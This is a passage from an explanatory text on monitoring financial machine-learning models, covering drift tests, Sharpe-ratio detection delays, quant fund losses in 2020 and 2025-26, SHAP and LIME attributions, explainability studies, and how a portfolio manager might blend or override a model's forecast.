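The population stability index measures how far an input has moved since training. An analyst divides the training data into bins, counts the proportion of companies in each, and compares it with the proportion today:

index = sum over all bins of (live − training) × ln(live ÷ training)

Suppose a fund's model uses each company's share-price volatility, and an analyst divides volatility into four bins that each contain a quarter of the companies in the training data.

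| Volatility bin | Training | Live | Difference | ln(live ÷ training) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 25% | 40% | 0.15 | 0.470 | 0.071 |
| Second | 25% | 30% | 0.05 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| Third | 25% | 20% | −0.05 | −0.223 | 0.011 |
| Lowest | 25% | 10% | −0.15 | −0.916 | 0.137 |
| Index | | | | | 0.228 |

The index is zero if nothing has moved. Here it is about 0.23, and more than half of that comes from the calmest bin, which has lost most of its companies.

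How strongly an index of 0.23 indicates a shift depends on the number of companies. With four bins and a large training set, the index would exceed roughly 7.8 ÷ n by chance only one time in twenty, where n is the number of live observations. That limit is 0.016 for 500 companies and 0.26 for 30, so 0.23 is strong evidence of a shift in a broad portfolio and weak evidence in a small one. As with returns, though, 500 companies count for fewer than 500 independent observations.

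The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the two distributions without bins. For each value of the input, the analyst finds the proportion of companies below it in the training data and now, and the statistic is the largest difference between the two. In the example, the proportions differ by 15, 20 and 15 percentage points at the edges of the bins, so the statistic is at least 0.20. If the distribution had not changed, the statistic would exceed about 0.06 one time in twenty with 500 companies, and about 0.24 with 30. The test detects shifts in the middle of a distribution better than shifts in the extremes, which are often what risk managers care about most.

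Both tests produce many false alarms when a model has many inputs. An analyst who checks 200 stable inputs at the 5% significance level should expect ten alarms. A real shift may also be harmless if the model gives that input little weight. More seriously, testing inputs does not involve returns, so neither test would necessarily have detected the change in the summer of 2025. Lenders also use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic to measure how well a model's scores separate borrowers who default from those who repay. If that separation shrinks, the relation between the inputs and default may have weakened.

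### Tests on forecasts and profit

To detect concept drift in a trading model, a fund has to compare the model's forecasts with what happened. It can track the average forecast error or the information coefficient, but it can't score a month-ahead forecast until the month is over. Suppose the monthly coefficient has averaged 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the true average falls to zero, the expected drop reaches two standard errors after (2 × 0.10 ÷ 0.05)², or 16, months.

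This check uses every company the model ranks, including those the fund never bought, so it can give an earlier warning than profit. But it can miss a problem among the few top-ranked shares the fund buys, as it did with one of the models Qian and colleagues tested.

Profit is what the fund cares about, but it is a slow indicator. Suppose a strategy's returns above the risk-free rate average 10% a year with a volatility of 10%, for a Sharpe ratio of 1, and its true Sharpe ratio then drops to 0. After one year the fund expects to be 10 percentage points short of its target, but luck alone would typically move the result by 10 points. After four years the expected shortfall is 40 points, and the typical effect of luck has grown only to 20, because good and bad years partly cancel out. Only then does the expected shortfall reach two standard errors. In general:

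years needed = (2 ÷ fall in the Sharpe ratio)²

| True Sharpe ratio before and after | Years until the expected shortfall is two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 6 to 0 | 0.11, or about six weeks |
| 2 to 0 | 1 |
| 1 to 0 | 4 |
| 1 to 0.5 | 16 |
| 0.4 to 0 | 25 |

Four years doesn't guarantee detection, since the measured shortfall will still be below two standard errors about half the time. Four years without the expected 10% annual return would leave a €500 million fund about €200 million short of its expected profit, ignoring compounding. The top row is realistic for some fast strategies, for which Kakushadze mentions Sharpe ratios above 6. The bottom row describes the invented fund after the adjustment for 100 attempts.

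That adjustment also affects the diagnosis. If the fund's staff still expect the backtested 1.3 from a model whose true figure has always been 0.4, they will see a shortfall build up just as if the model had drifted. The shortfall should reach two standard errors after about five years, even though nothing in the market has changed.

A fund can detect drift sooner by accepting more false alarms. One standard method keeps a running total of shortfalls, subtracts a small allowance each month, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. If monthly returns are normally distributed and the fund allows one false alarm every ten years, the usual approximation gives an average delay of about 29 months in detecting a fall in the annualized Sharpe ratio from 1 to 0. Allowing one every five years cuts the delay to about 20 months.

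### What judgement adds

During those months or years, poor returns could come from either drift or bad luck. Even a healthy strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 makes nothing or loses money in about one year out of six. Someone who knows the business can look for evidence outside the returns, such as a data supplier changing a definition, a new rule altering how companies report profits, or brokers describing forced selling by other funds. Any of these would justify acting well before the fourth year.

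The practitioners Svetlova and Arnoldi interviewed emphasised continuous monitoring, including formal tests such as the two above and comparisons of a model's output with benchmarks. One said that drift is sometimes very clear but can happen very swiftly, because AI models are "great accelerators", and that it is often difficult to step in early enough. Assessments therefore often have to combine historical data with experience, or what another interviewee called "domain knowledge". Svetlova and Arnoldi add that a model can drift in routine conditions, when new data amplify small biases in the original training set.

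This evidence comes from very few people and doesn't establish that experienced staff recognise drift earlier or more accurately than the tests do. Their judgement can also be self-serving. The researcher who built a model can blame poor returns on bad luck for years, while a colleague who never liked it can declare it broken after one poor quarter, and the returns may not show which of them is right.

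### The losses of 2020

Many quantitative funds lost money when share prices collapsed in March 2020. Kakushadze, writing in early April, argued that the losses from one common strategy, statistical arbitrage, were not a malfunction. A fund using this strategy buys some shares and shorts an equal amount of others, meaning it borrows and sells them in the hope of buying them back cheaper. In a simple version, when the share prices of two similar companies diverge, the fund buys the one that has lagged and shorts the other, expecting the gap to close.

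In March, investors sold index funds and futures with no regard for which companies normally move together. The price gaps between those companies widened, and the strategy kept adding to its losing positions. Once losses passed their limits, managers had to close positions in the same falling market, which pushed prices further apart. Borrowing shares to short also became harder and more expensive. Kakushadze compares the strategy to selling insurance against a crash, which brings steady income in normal times and occasional heavy losses. On this view, the models hadn't drifted, and retraining would not have removed the risk, which their owners had either accepted or failed to understand.

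His explanation fits strategies that hold shares for days or weeks, and it covers only the crash. Renaissance Technologies, which Bloomberg said ran the world's biggest quant hedge fund, had further trouble in the rebound. By the end of October, its long-biased fund was down about 20% for the year and its market-neutral fund about 27%. The firm told investors it had hedged too little in March and then too much from April to June, because its models had "overcompensated" for the earlier trouble. In a September letter, it said models trained on historical data could be expected to behave abnormally in such an abnormal year.

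Renaissance's own account of the long-biased fund's underperformance points to data drift, followed by a poor adjustment to it. Overfitting from the start is an unlikely explanation, because the fund gained 34% in 2011, according to Institutional Investor. Bad luck in a difficult year is also not enough, because similar funds did much better. Equity market-neutral funds lost 3.1% on average, according to Aurum Funds, and D.E. Shaw's main fund was up about 15%. Renaissance's fund gained 22.7% in 2024, so its approach had not permanently stopped working. But the firm had also assigned more people to its funds in 2020, so the recovery doesn't show how the unrevised models would have done.

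### The losses of 2025 and 2026

The losses in the summer of 2025 came more slowly. MSCI cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that quant equity managers lost 4.2% between June and late July. *How hedge funds performed in turbulent July* (Mackenzie and Mandl, 2025) reported that systematic funds trading shares rebounded after July 25 and recovered half of that month's losses. They ended July down 2% but still up 10% for the year.

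MSCI examined the most heavily shorted fifth of American shares. The volatile shares in that group rose more than the separate effects of short interest and volatility, added together, would predict. A fund that was short these shares would therefore have lost more than a standard risk model implied. Correlations within several popular groups of shares fell at the same time, which MSCI interprets as a sign that funds were leaving crowded positions.

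This is a plausible case of a relation that changed temporarily, but the evidence is limited. MSCI did not have the funds' holdings, chose its dates after the losses were known, and sells the crowding scores it recommends for monitoring. Several groups of shares moved about twice as much as its model had forecast, or more. A single move of two standard deviations happens by chance in about one period in twenty, and these groups overlap. Bad luck is still possible, particularly since some of the moves reversed in late July.

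Renaissance's long-biased fund then lost 14.39% in October 2025, according to Institutional Investor, and gained 12.65% in November, according to *Renaissance's Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (Taub, 2025). The Wall Street Journal blamed the loss on meme stocks, shares that surge on social media enthusiasm, and said Renaissance was exploring changes to parts of its models, according to HedgeCo.Net's *Renaissance Reconsiders Its "Ignore the Noise" Playbook After Meme-Stock Whiplash*. The quick recovery suggests a temporary disruption more than lasting drift, but it doesn't rule out a weakness that will lose money whenever such shares surge again.

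The fund had another poor stretch in the first half of 2026. A 9.2% gain in July more than recovered the six months of losses, according to a person close to the firm cited in News Anyway's *Quant Hedge Funds July Outperformance Laid Bare as Rivals Stumble* (2026).

### Retrain, reduce, suspend or wait

A firm that suspects drift has four main choices, each of which can be a mistake.

| Choice | When it helps | Error it risks |
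|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model on recent data | The relation has changed and will stay changed | Learning a temporary disturbance as if it were lasting |
| Reduce its positions | The cause is unclear and further losses would be serious | Losing part of a recovery, or keeping part of a dead strategy |
| Suspend it | The data are faulty or the original reason for the trade has gone | Selling at the bottom and missing the rebound |
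| Wait | The loss is within the range expected when the model was approved | Years of losses or missing profit |

Retraining a model after a relation changes requires data from after the change, which are scarce at first. If the change happened three months ago, a model that forecasts monthly returns has only three new dates to learn from. Weighting them heavily risks overfitting, while mixing them with ten years of older data barely changes the model. Each retrained version that researchers try also raises the risk that the one they choose did well by chance. Renaissance's hedging in 2020 illustrates the danger of adjusting too strongly to the latest shock.

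The table compares the other three choices using the late-2025 returns of the firm's long-biased fund. It assumes that the firm decided at the end of October, ignores trading costs, and adds a hypothetical November that repeats October's loss.

| Decision at the end of October | Two-month result with the actual November | Two-month result if October's loss had repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | −3.6% | −26.7% |
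| Halve all positions | −9.0% | −20.5% |
| Suspend | −14.4% | −14.4% |

Waiting was clearly best in hindsight, but nobody at the firm knew in October what would happen in November. Halving the positions was never the best choice or the worst, which is why it appeals to people who can't diagnose the problem. A firm can keep running a suspended model without trading on its forecasts. It can then still measure the model's accuracy, but it can't learn how the model's own orders would have moved prices.

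Few firms wait long enough for the results to be statistically conclusive. cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026) reported that the quantitative hedge fund Engineers Gate parted with most of a team that combined systematic investing with company analysis after 18 months because the team's performance was not good enough. A team with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 would have about an 11% chance of making no money over 18 months. The firm may have been right to act anyway, since it could use the money elsewhere and its founder was also worried about funds all leaving the same positions at once.

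Clients can also force the decision by withdrawing their money, even when a manager is statistically justified in waiting four years. Renaissance's long-biased fund managed nearly $36 billion at the beginning of 2020 and just under $20 billion by late 2025, despite a strong 2024. Losses account for some of that fall, and withdrawals presumably account for much of the rest.

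## Checking whether an output is plausible

A fund may need years to find out whether its model has drifted, but it still has to place orders tomorrow morning. Overnight, its staff can check the forecasts that matter most, such as the one behind the invented fund's proposed €15 million purchase of the pump maker. These checks can catch bad data and show what a forecast depends on, though they can't prove it right. This helps the manager decide whether her own information should change the trade.

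### Five steps for one forecast

The cheapest steps come first, because a data error makes the others pointless.

1. **Inspect the data.** Compare each input with its recent values and its original source. If the company split its shares two for one and the software missed it, the price will seem to have halved overnight.
2. **Compare the forecast with a simple model's.** Suppose a linear regression on the same inputs forecasts that the pump maker will beat the market by 1.2 percentage points, while the fund's neural network forecasts 2.0. The regression may be wrong, but the difference of 0.8 depends on patterns that only the network uses.
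3. **Find the inputs that drove the output.** SHAP and LIME are the usual tools.
4. **Ask for a mechanism.** Someone should be able to say why these inputs would predict a higher return, and why other investors haven't already bought the shares.
5. **Look for facts the model could not have seen.** The executive's departure is one.

A financial consultant told Svetlova and Arnoldi that he learns of many factors AI misses only by going through each item of the balance sheet and income statement with the client. A portfolio manager rarely has such access on the morning of a trade. With an hour or two before orders go out, and perhaps ten minutes per company, she can check about ten forecasts. It makes sense to choose the largest purchases and those where the two models disagree most.

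Her outside fact is more useful once she knows which inputs drove the forecast. If the forecast rests mainly on sales growth, and the departing executive ran the best-selling line, the news directly undermines it. If the forecast rests on the shares being cheap, the news may matter less.

### How SHAP and LIME attribute a forecast

SHAP uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP, the players are the model's inputs, and the payoff is the difference between the forecast being explained and the model's average forecast. The software calculates how much the forecast changes when each input becomes known, then averages that change over every order in which the inputs could become known.

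Suppose the network uses only sales growth and momentum, and its average forecast is zero. Given only the pump maker's sales growth, it forecasts 0.8 points on average. Given only the momentum, it forecasts 0.4, and given both, it forecasts 2.0.

| Order in which inputs become known | Added by sales growth | Added by momentum |
|---|---|---|
| Sales growth, then momentum | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Momentum, then sales growth | 1.6 | 0.4 |
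| Average, or SHAP value | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The two SHAP values add up to the full forecast of 2.0. But the separate effects, 0.8 and 0.4, add up to only 1.2, which matches the regression's forecast. The other 0.8 appears only when a company has both fast growth and strong momentum. SHAP assigns half of it to each input, so the usual bar chart doesn't show that it comes from the combination. The manager should ask how many companies in the training data had both. If there were only a few, overfitting could easily explain the extra 0.8.

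For any number of inputs, the SHAP value of input i is:

φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! ÷ d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here d is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set S, and v(S) is the average forecast when only the inputs in S are known. Twenty inputs form more than a million sets, so for many models the software estimates the answer from a sample of them.

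When an input is unknown, the software usually fills it in with values from other companies, and the result depends on which companies it uses. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions of the method that differ in this choice. In the pump example, fast-growing companies may also tend to have strong momentum. If the software fills in missing momentum or growth from similar companies, either input alone might produce a forecast of 1.2. Both SHAP values would then be 1.0, although the network and its forecast haven't changed.

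Many financial inputs are correlated in this way. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu, 2026) cites earlier work by Aas and colleagues showing that versions of SHAP that ignore such correlations can mislead. Sampling can also make SHAP's results differ between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes a model that refused a loan. One run of SHAP highlighted the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. A second run, with the same model and applicant, highlighted savings, the checking account and credit history. Such differences occurred even when the model was highly confident. Anyone who relies on SHAP should therefore run it several times and ignore rankings that change.

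LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) explains a single forecast by fitting a simple model around it. The software creates thousands of slightly altered copies of the pump maker's data, for example with growth a little higher or momentum a little lower, and has the network forecast a return for each. The software then fits a linear regression to these forecasts, giving more weight to copies that resemble the real company. A slope of 0.15 for sales growth would mean that, near the company's actual figures, one more percentage point of growth raises the forecast by about 0.15 points. The slopes depend on how widely the software varies the inputs, and some copies may combine values that no real company has.

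### Why an attribution is not a cause

One of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees described loan applicants who knew only that "length of employment" had counted in their refusal. A negative SHAP value would only confirm that an applicant's time in the job had lowered the score. To find out whether that time was too long or too short, the lender would have to rerun the model with different lengths of employment. If ten years scores worse than five, the model penalizes the longer stay, at least for that applicant.

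The lender would then know how the model behaves, but not whether staying in a job makes people default. Long service may simply be common in a shrinking industry whose workers are about to lose their jobs. In that case, the model will wrongly penalize long-serving staff in a growing industry, and no attribution will reveal the mistake. Several of the people Svetlova and Arnoldi interviewed said they had dealt with explainability effectively by using such tools. Svetlova and Arnoldi disagree because the tools report correlations, and add that financial institutions still make little use of methods designed to find causes.

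An input can also drive the holdings without earning money. Liang and colleagues traced each input's effect from portfolio weights to returns after trading costs, using two machine-learning models in simulated daily trading from 2006 to 2024. Some short-term signals had little influence on the holdings but caused a lot of trading. Such a signal could raise the return before costs but lower it after costs. The evidence for individual inputs was weak, because about 10% of the yearly attributions to the Sharpe ratio were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about 5%.

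Even so, the attributions were useful in combination. Liang and colleagues used them to automatically give more weight to inputs that had helped in earlier periods and less to those that had hurt. The neural network's Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.83, and its average daily turnover fell from 26.7% to 13.0%, so much of the gain came from trading less. This result also comes from a backtest, but it suggests that a fund may get more from attributions by feeding them into a tested rule than by asking a manager to interpret them one at a time.

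### When nobody can explain the model

Asking for a mechanism assumes that somebody can supply one. Hansen and Borch use the term "critical model uncertainty" for the inability to explain how and why a model arrives at its predictions. In their account, a neural network reduces uncertainty about the market by turning noisy data into a forecast, but creates uncertainty about the forecast itself.

James March and Herbert Simon observed that people in organizations who receive a conclusion without the evidence behind it can't judge it directly, so they have to rely on their confidence in its source. Traders have always been in this position with a colleague's research, but they could ask the colleague to explain it. With a deep network, even the developers may be unable to explain the output. A software developer who had worked at a high-frequency trading firm in Chicago compared its machine-learning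 models to a coin toss, because neither users nor developers were sure what the machines were doing.

Opacity makes overfitting harder to detect, since nobody can inspect the pattern the model found and recognize it as an accident of the data. Twelve of the 45 machine-learning practitioners in Hansen and Borch's study raised overfitting as a concern. Opacity also makes it hard to predict how a model will behave in a crash. One portfolio manager who had moved into selling analytics wanted a model transparent enough to show its basic logic but too complex for competitors to copy easily.

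The British hedge fund's managers refused its best-performing model because they put explanation first, and Hansen and Borch cite press reports that Man Group and BlackRock also shelved models they found too opaque to explain. *The AI explainability barrier is lowering*, an undated Risk.net article, reports that hard-to-understand models take longer to approve for live trading, but that the problem is easing. Borch is less optimistic, and the announcement of his 2026 book describes trading systems that are becoming more opaque even to their designers.

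Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied a trading firm that kept its neural network and tried to explain the predictions it acted on. They found that explaining the predictions was a kind of interaction between people and machine, in which people described the machine in human terms (anthropomorphism) and human thinking in machine terms (technomorphism). Borch and Min compare the relationship to companionship between species. A dog owner may learn to predict the animal's behavior well without knowing how its brain works, and traders may similarly learn how a network tends to behave. This familiarity is useful while conditions stay the same, but it offers little help in a situation that is new to the network.

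### Explanations that would fit anything

People are good at finding reasons for a result they have already seen, as one of Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees noticed among finance professionals. The pump maker's momentum could be a reason to buy, because investors react slowly to good news, or to sell, because they have become too enthusiastic. A manager who sees the attribution first can choose whichever explanation fits it.

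The value of asking for a mechanism therefore depends on how often people can explain a worthless signal. Suppose a fund has 100 signals with good backtests, of which 10 are real, and its reviewers can explain 7 of those 10.

| Share of the 90 worthless signals that reviewers can explain | Worthless signals approved | Real signals approved | Share of approved signals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
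| 10% | 9 | 7 | 44% |
| 30% | 27 | 7 | 21% |
| 70% | 63 | 7 | 10% |

In the bottom row, the requirement doesn't increase the share of approved signals that are real, which stays at a tenth, and the fund rejects three real ones. In the top row, the fund rejects the same three, but the signals it keeps are more than four times as likely to be real as those it had before the review. Neither Hansen and Borch nor Svetlova and Arnoldi measured how often practitioners can explain noise, so we can't tell from their interviews which row is closest to a real firm.

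The hedge fund's rejected model doesn't settle this either, because the fund never traded on it.

A firm could measure the problem in its own staff by showing reviewers a mixture of true attributions and ones with the signs secretly reversed, and asking them to explain each. If they explain the reversed ones just as easily, their approval means very little. Reviewers can also write down the mechanism they expect before they see the attribution. A good mechanism should predict something else that they can check. If investors are slow to notice sales growth, for example, the effect should be stronger among companies that few analysts follow.

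### Whether explanations help people find errors

Experiments published in 2026 provide little evidence that explanations alone help people recognize a wrong output. The closest to finance is by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues, some of whom work at Feedzai, which makes fraud-detection software. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, carried out 3,735 case reviews across five datasets, one of which consisted of real transactions. Reviewers saw some cases without an explanation and others with a bar chart of SHAP values and reasons in words. They decided whether each case was risky and rated their confidence.

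None of the eight versions of SHAP made participants' decisions more accurate, but the explanations consistently made participants more confident. If a manager feels surer about the pump purchase after reading a SHAP chart, that feeling is not evidence that the decision is right. The experiment did not test whether SHAP helps a researcher find a faulty input or repair a model, which may be a better use for it.

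*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studies explanations written by language models. The researchers showed high-school graduates eight answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, half of them wrong, and paid a bonus for each correct judgment. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's accuracy and acceptance rates.

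| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

An argument for the answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only arguments on both sides clearly lowered acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format truly improved people's ability to tell the two apart. Their figures are less decisive, because people who read arguments on both sides and people who read the full reasoning each judged 60.4% of answers correctly. Those who saw the answer alone judged 53.8% correctly, and with about 200 judgments in each group, a difference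 of that size could easily be chance.

Accepting a wrong output is expensive in trading, so the two-sided format is still worth copying. Before a large purchase, the manager could have a colleague or the software write the case against it.

The kind of explanation also seems to matter. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on fact-checking, people who saw explanations that quoted the relevant evidence and tied it to the verdict did not rely on wrong advice more than people who saw no explanation. Readers may spot contradictions more easily when they can see the evidence, although selective quotation could still mislead them. According to *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), some studies find that explanations reduce excessive reliance on AI, while others find that they increase it.

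Quoting evidence for a news-based forecast is hard. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) notes that SHAP and LIME are difficult to interpret when a forecast draws on a collection of articles. Language models can write a more readable explanation, but if they produce it separately from the forecast, it may not describe how the forecast was made.

### Rules that a person can edit

Another approach is to build the system from rules that people can read. *SHARP* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper co-written by Morgan Stanley staff, describes a trading system in which a language model reads news about each company and applies a short list of written rules. Under one rule, the model reduces all its positive return estimates by 30% if the VIX, an index of expected share-price volatility, is above 25. Another caps the model's confidence at 0.4 when there are fewer than three news articles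 about a company.

A manager can dispute such a rule just as investors once disputed the growth rate in a valuation. Suppose the model's estimate for a share is 2% and the VIX is at 28, so the rule cuts the estimate by 30%, to 1.4%. If she thinks 30% is too harsh and changes it to 10%, the estimate should become 1.8%. She doesn't have to retrain anything or change the other rules.

In the experiments, software edited the list of rules. It examined the 20 worst trading days in a four-month training period, looked for rules that had repeatedly contributed to the losses, and proposed changes to individual rules. It then tested the new list on a further month and kept it only if the results were about as good as the best so far, or better. After five rounds, Chen and colleagues froze the list and traded it in simulation for two months. They repeated this over three periods and in three groups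 of 16 shares.

With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the average return across the three groups was 20.9% with edited rules and 0.6% with the original ones. For technology shares, the return was 33.2%. When the software could rewrite the instructions as free text, it lost 12.1%, and the rules gradually turned into prose whose thresholds changed for no traceable reason. This supports editing one rule at a time, but the test covered only 122 trading days. The standard error of a Sharpe ratio over that period is about 1.4, so even the ratio of 2.45 for technology shares is less than two standard errors above zero. The simulation also ignored how the system's own orders would affect prices.

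The list of rules may not fully describe what the system does, because the language model applies the rules itself and no separate program enforces them. A manager who changes 30% to 10% should therefore check that the estimates move by the expected amount. She can also delete a rule and rerun the forecast, which tests the rule's influence more directly than relying on the model's list of the rules it used.

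Readable rules can still be overfitted, and common sense offers little protection against this, as one of the software's edits shows. The original list had the model discount good news if the share had already risen by more than 3% over five days, on the reasonable assumption that the price already reflected the news. For technology shares, the software reversed this rule and treated the recent rise as a reason to expect further gains, which suited the 2025 rally. Investor inertia is a plausible explanation for the new rule, so a reviewer who had approved the old rule could easily have approved the new one too.

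## Deciding whether to override and by how much

The manager of the invented fund has checked the pump maker's data, looked at what drove the forecast and read about the executive's departure. She still has to decide how much to buy, from nothing up to the €15 million implied by the model's forecast.

### Six kinds of correction

| Correction | What the manager would do | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
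|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Cancel the pump purchase | The input data are wrong, or a new fact makes the forecast worthless | The fund loses whatever the forecast got right |
| Resizing | Buy €5 million instead of €15 million | She has a specific doubt but isn't sure of it | A small cut is easy to make without a good reason |
| Excluding a group | Hold no engineering companies | One cause, such as a new tariff, affects them all and the model has no data on it | One mistake affects many positions |
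| Blending forecasts | Average her own forecast with the model's | Both have a record from which to judge their accuracy | Few managers write their forecasts down |
| Cutting total risk | Halve every position | She is worried about the market or the model as a whole | Expected profit halves too |
| Suspending the model | Stop trading on its forecasts | A data feed has failed, or the reason for the strategy has gone | The fund misses any recovery |

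An override should match the doubt that prompted it. If a manager is nervous about the whole market and vetoes five purchases she happens to dislike, she changes which shares the fund owns but barely reduces its risk.

The result also depends on where she enters the correction. If she cancels the pump order after the optimiser has run, the €15 million stays in cash. If she bans the share before the optimiser runs, the software will probably spread the money over similar companies, including competitors that the same news might help or hurt. Changing the forecast usually works better, because the optimiser can then adjust the position to fit the rest of the portfolio.

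### The broken leg

An override can help when a person has relevant information that the model lacks. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in a 1954 book comparing clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody learns that he has broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the forecast, because the injury makes him very unlikely to go. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are too rare.

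The example works because the fact is easy to verify, has a large and obvious effect, and is missing from the formula. In markets, the fact must also still be missing from the price. Svetlova and Arnoldi mention that a model may adapt too slowly to central bank policy shifts and political turmoil. But every investor hears about a rate decision within seconds, so knowing about it gives a manager no advantage over the market, even if her model doesn't account for it. A report in an engineering trade journal may take longer to affect the price.

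The argument is easy to abuse, since every case is exceptional in some way. Meehl quoted another psychologist, Gordon Allport, who thought it a fallacy to conclude that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of reoffending because 80% of delinquents from similar homes do. Although Allport was right that this delinquent will either reoffend or not, someone who knows nothing else about the delinquent can't make a better estimate than 80%. Likewise, every company in the fund is different in some way, so a difference is a reason to override only when the manager can explain how it will change the return.

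She can work out how often her reasons need to be good ones. Suppose the shares she vetoes would have beaten the market by 2 points when her reason is bad and lagged it by 4 points when her reason is good. Vetoes then break even if she is right one time in three:

break-even share = gain missed ÷ (gain missed + loss avoided) = 2 ÷ (2 + 4)

If the model is weaker than it looks and those shares would have gained only 1 point, she needs to be right one time in five. A manager with a poor model can therefore make more mistaken vetoes than one with a good model before vetoing lowers returns. With a good model, real broken-leg cases should be rare among the many reasons for a veto that come to mind.

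Some large firms worry more about staff who never object. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reported in October 2026 that Man Group's chief investment officer, Greg Bond, had warned of "cognitive surrender", in which employees become too dependent on AI outputs. Citadel encourages its fundamental investment teams to use AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings, but to form investment theses themselves. This lets people commit to a view before an AI's answer influences them. But these firms charge clients for human judgement, so their praise of it at a conference is weak evidence that it improves returns.

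### Combining two forecasts

Most disagreements involve no broken leg. Suppose the model forecasts that the pump maker will beat the market by 2% over the month, and the manager forecasts that it will lag by 1%. The typical error, meaning the standard deviation of the difference between a forecast and the actual return, is 4 percentage points for the model and 6 for the manager. Both forecasts are unbiased, meaning neither is too high or too low on average.

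A blend gives the model's forecast a weight of w and hers a weight of 1 − w. Because both are unbiased, the blend is too, so the best w is the one that makes its error smallest. If the two typical errors are a for the model and b for the manager, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, the variance of the blend's error is:

w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)ρab

This is a U-shaped curve in w. Setting its slope to zero gives the lowest point:

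w = (b² − ρab) ÷ (a² + b² − 2ρab)

With independent errors, ρ is zero and w is 36 ÷ (16 + 36), or 0.69. The combined forecast is 0.69 × 2% + 0.31 × (−1%), or about 1.1%. With a correlation of 0.5, w rises to 24 ÷ 28, or 0.86, and the combined forecast is about 1.6%.

| | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the model | 69% | 86% |
| Combined forecast | 1.1% | 1.6% |
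| Typical error of the blend | 3.3 points | 3.9 points |
| Purchase, if size is proportional to the forecast | €8.1 million | €11.8 million |
| Her own forecast that would justify buying nothing | −4.5% | −12% |

In both cases, the right correction is for the trader to buy less than the model recommends. She disagrees with the model about the direction, but vetoing the purchase would mean relying only on her forecast, which is less accurate than the model's. She would have to be much more pessimistic to justify buying nothing.

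The right-hand column is probably more realistic. An unforeseen fire at the factory would add the same amount to the model's error and the manager's. If such surprises typically move the share by about 3.5 points a month, they alone produce a correlation of roughly 0.5. She may also have seen the model's forecast before making her own. Once the correlation reaches 0.67, her forecast gets no weight. Above that, the formula gives it a negative weight, so the fund would buy more pump shares because she is gloomy about them. Few firms could estimate the correlation well enough to justify that.

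With fifty recorded forecasts, for example, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.5 might fall anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.7. Even if the firm knew both typical errors exactly, its estimate of her best weight could then be anything from about a quarter to slightly below zero. A simple average avoids the estimation, but if the true correlation is 0.5, the average has a typical error of 4.4 points, which is worse than using the model alone.

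The weights also can't correct a model whose forecasts are too extreme, as an overfitted model's often are, because they always add up to one. The Black-Litterman framework, a method for building portfolios, starts from the returns implied by market prices and adjusts them according to the investor's views. Kashyap (2013) points out in *The Circle of Investment* that the framework requires a confidence level for each view, and proposes a systematic way to set one. A manager can treat a model's forecast the same way, as a view in which she has limited confidence.

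The executive's departure is a fact the model lacks, so estimating its effect and adding that to the model's forecast makes more sense than blending, which suits two opinions about the same share. Suppose the manager thinks the news will take 6 points off the share price once investors absorb it. Because the trade press has already published it, she sees only a one-in-four chance that the price doesn't yet reflect it. The expected effect is −1.5 points, which lowers the forecast from 2% to 0.5% and the purchase to €3.75 million, close to the €5 million she chose. If she were sure that nobody else had noticed the news, the forecast would be −4%, and a veto would be right. Trading costs could also justify a veto, because a cost of 0.4% would use up most of a 0.5% gain.

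### What overrides cost a whole portfolio

One mistaken override hardly affects a fund with hundreds of positions, but a habit of overriding does. Richard Grinold's fundamental law of active management, published in 1989, gives a rough idea of the cost. Later researchers added a transfer coefficient, which gives:

information ratio = transfer coefficient × information coefficient × √(independent bets per year)

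The information ratio is the average annual return above a benchmark divided by the volatility of that excess return. The transfer coefficient is the correlation between the risk-adjusted positions implied by the forecasts and the positions the fund holds. It equals 1 if the fund follows its model exactly.

A model with an information coefficient of 0.03 and 2,500 independent bets a year has an information ratio of 0.03 × 50, or 1.5. If overrides reduce the transfer coefficient to 0.8, the ratio falls to 1.2. Traders might make up the loss with their own bets. When two sets of bets are independent and the fund sizes them well, the squares of their information ratios add up, so the traders' bets need a ratio of √(1.5² − 1.2²), or 0.9. With 100 independent bets a year, the traders need an information coefficient of 0.9 ÷ 10, or 0.09.

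| Transfer coefficient | Model's information ratio | Human information coefficient needed, with 100 bets a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1.43 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.12 |

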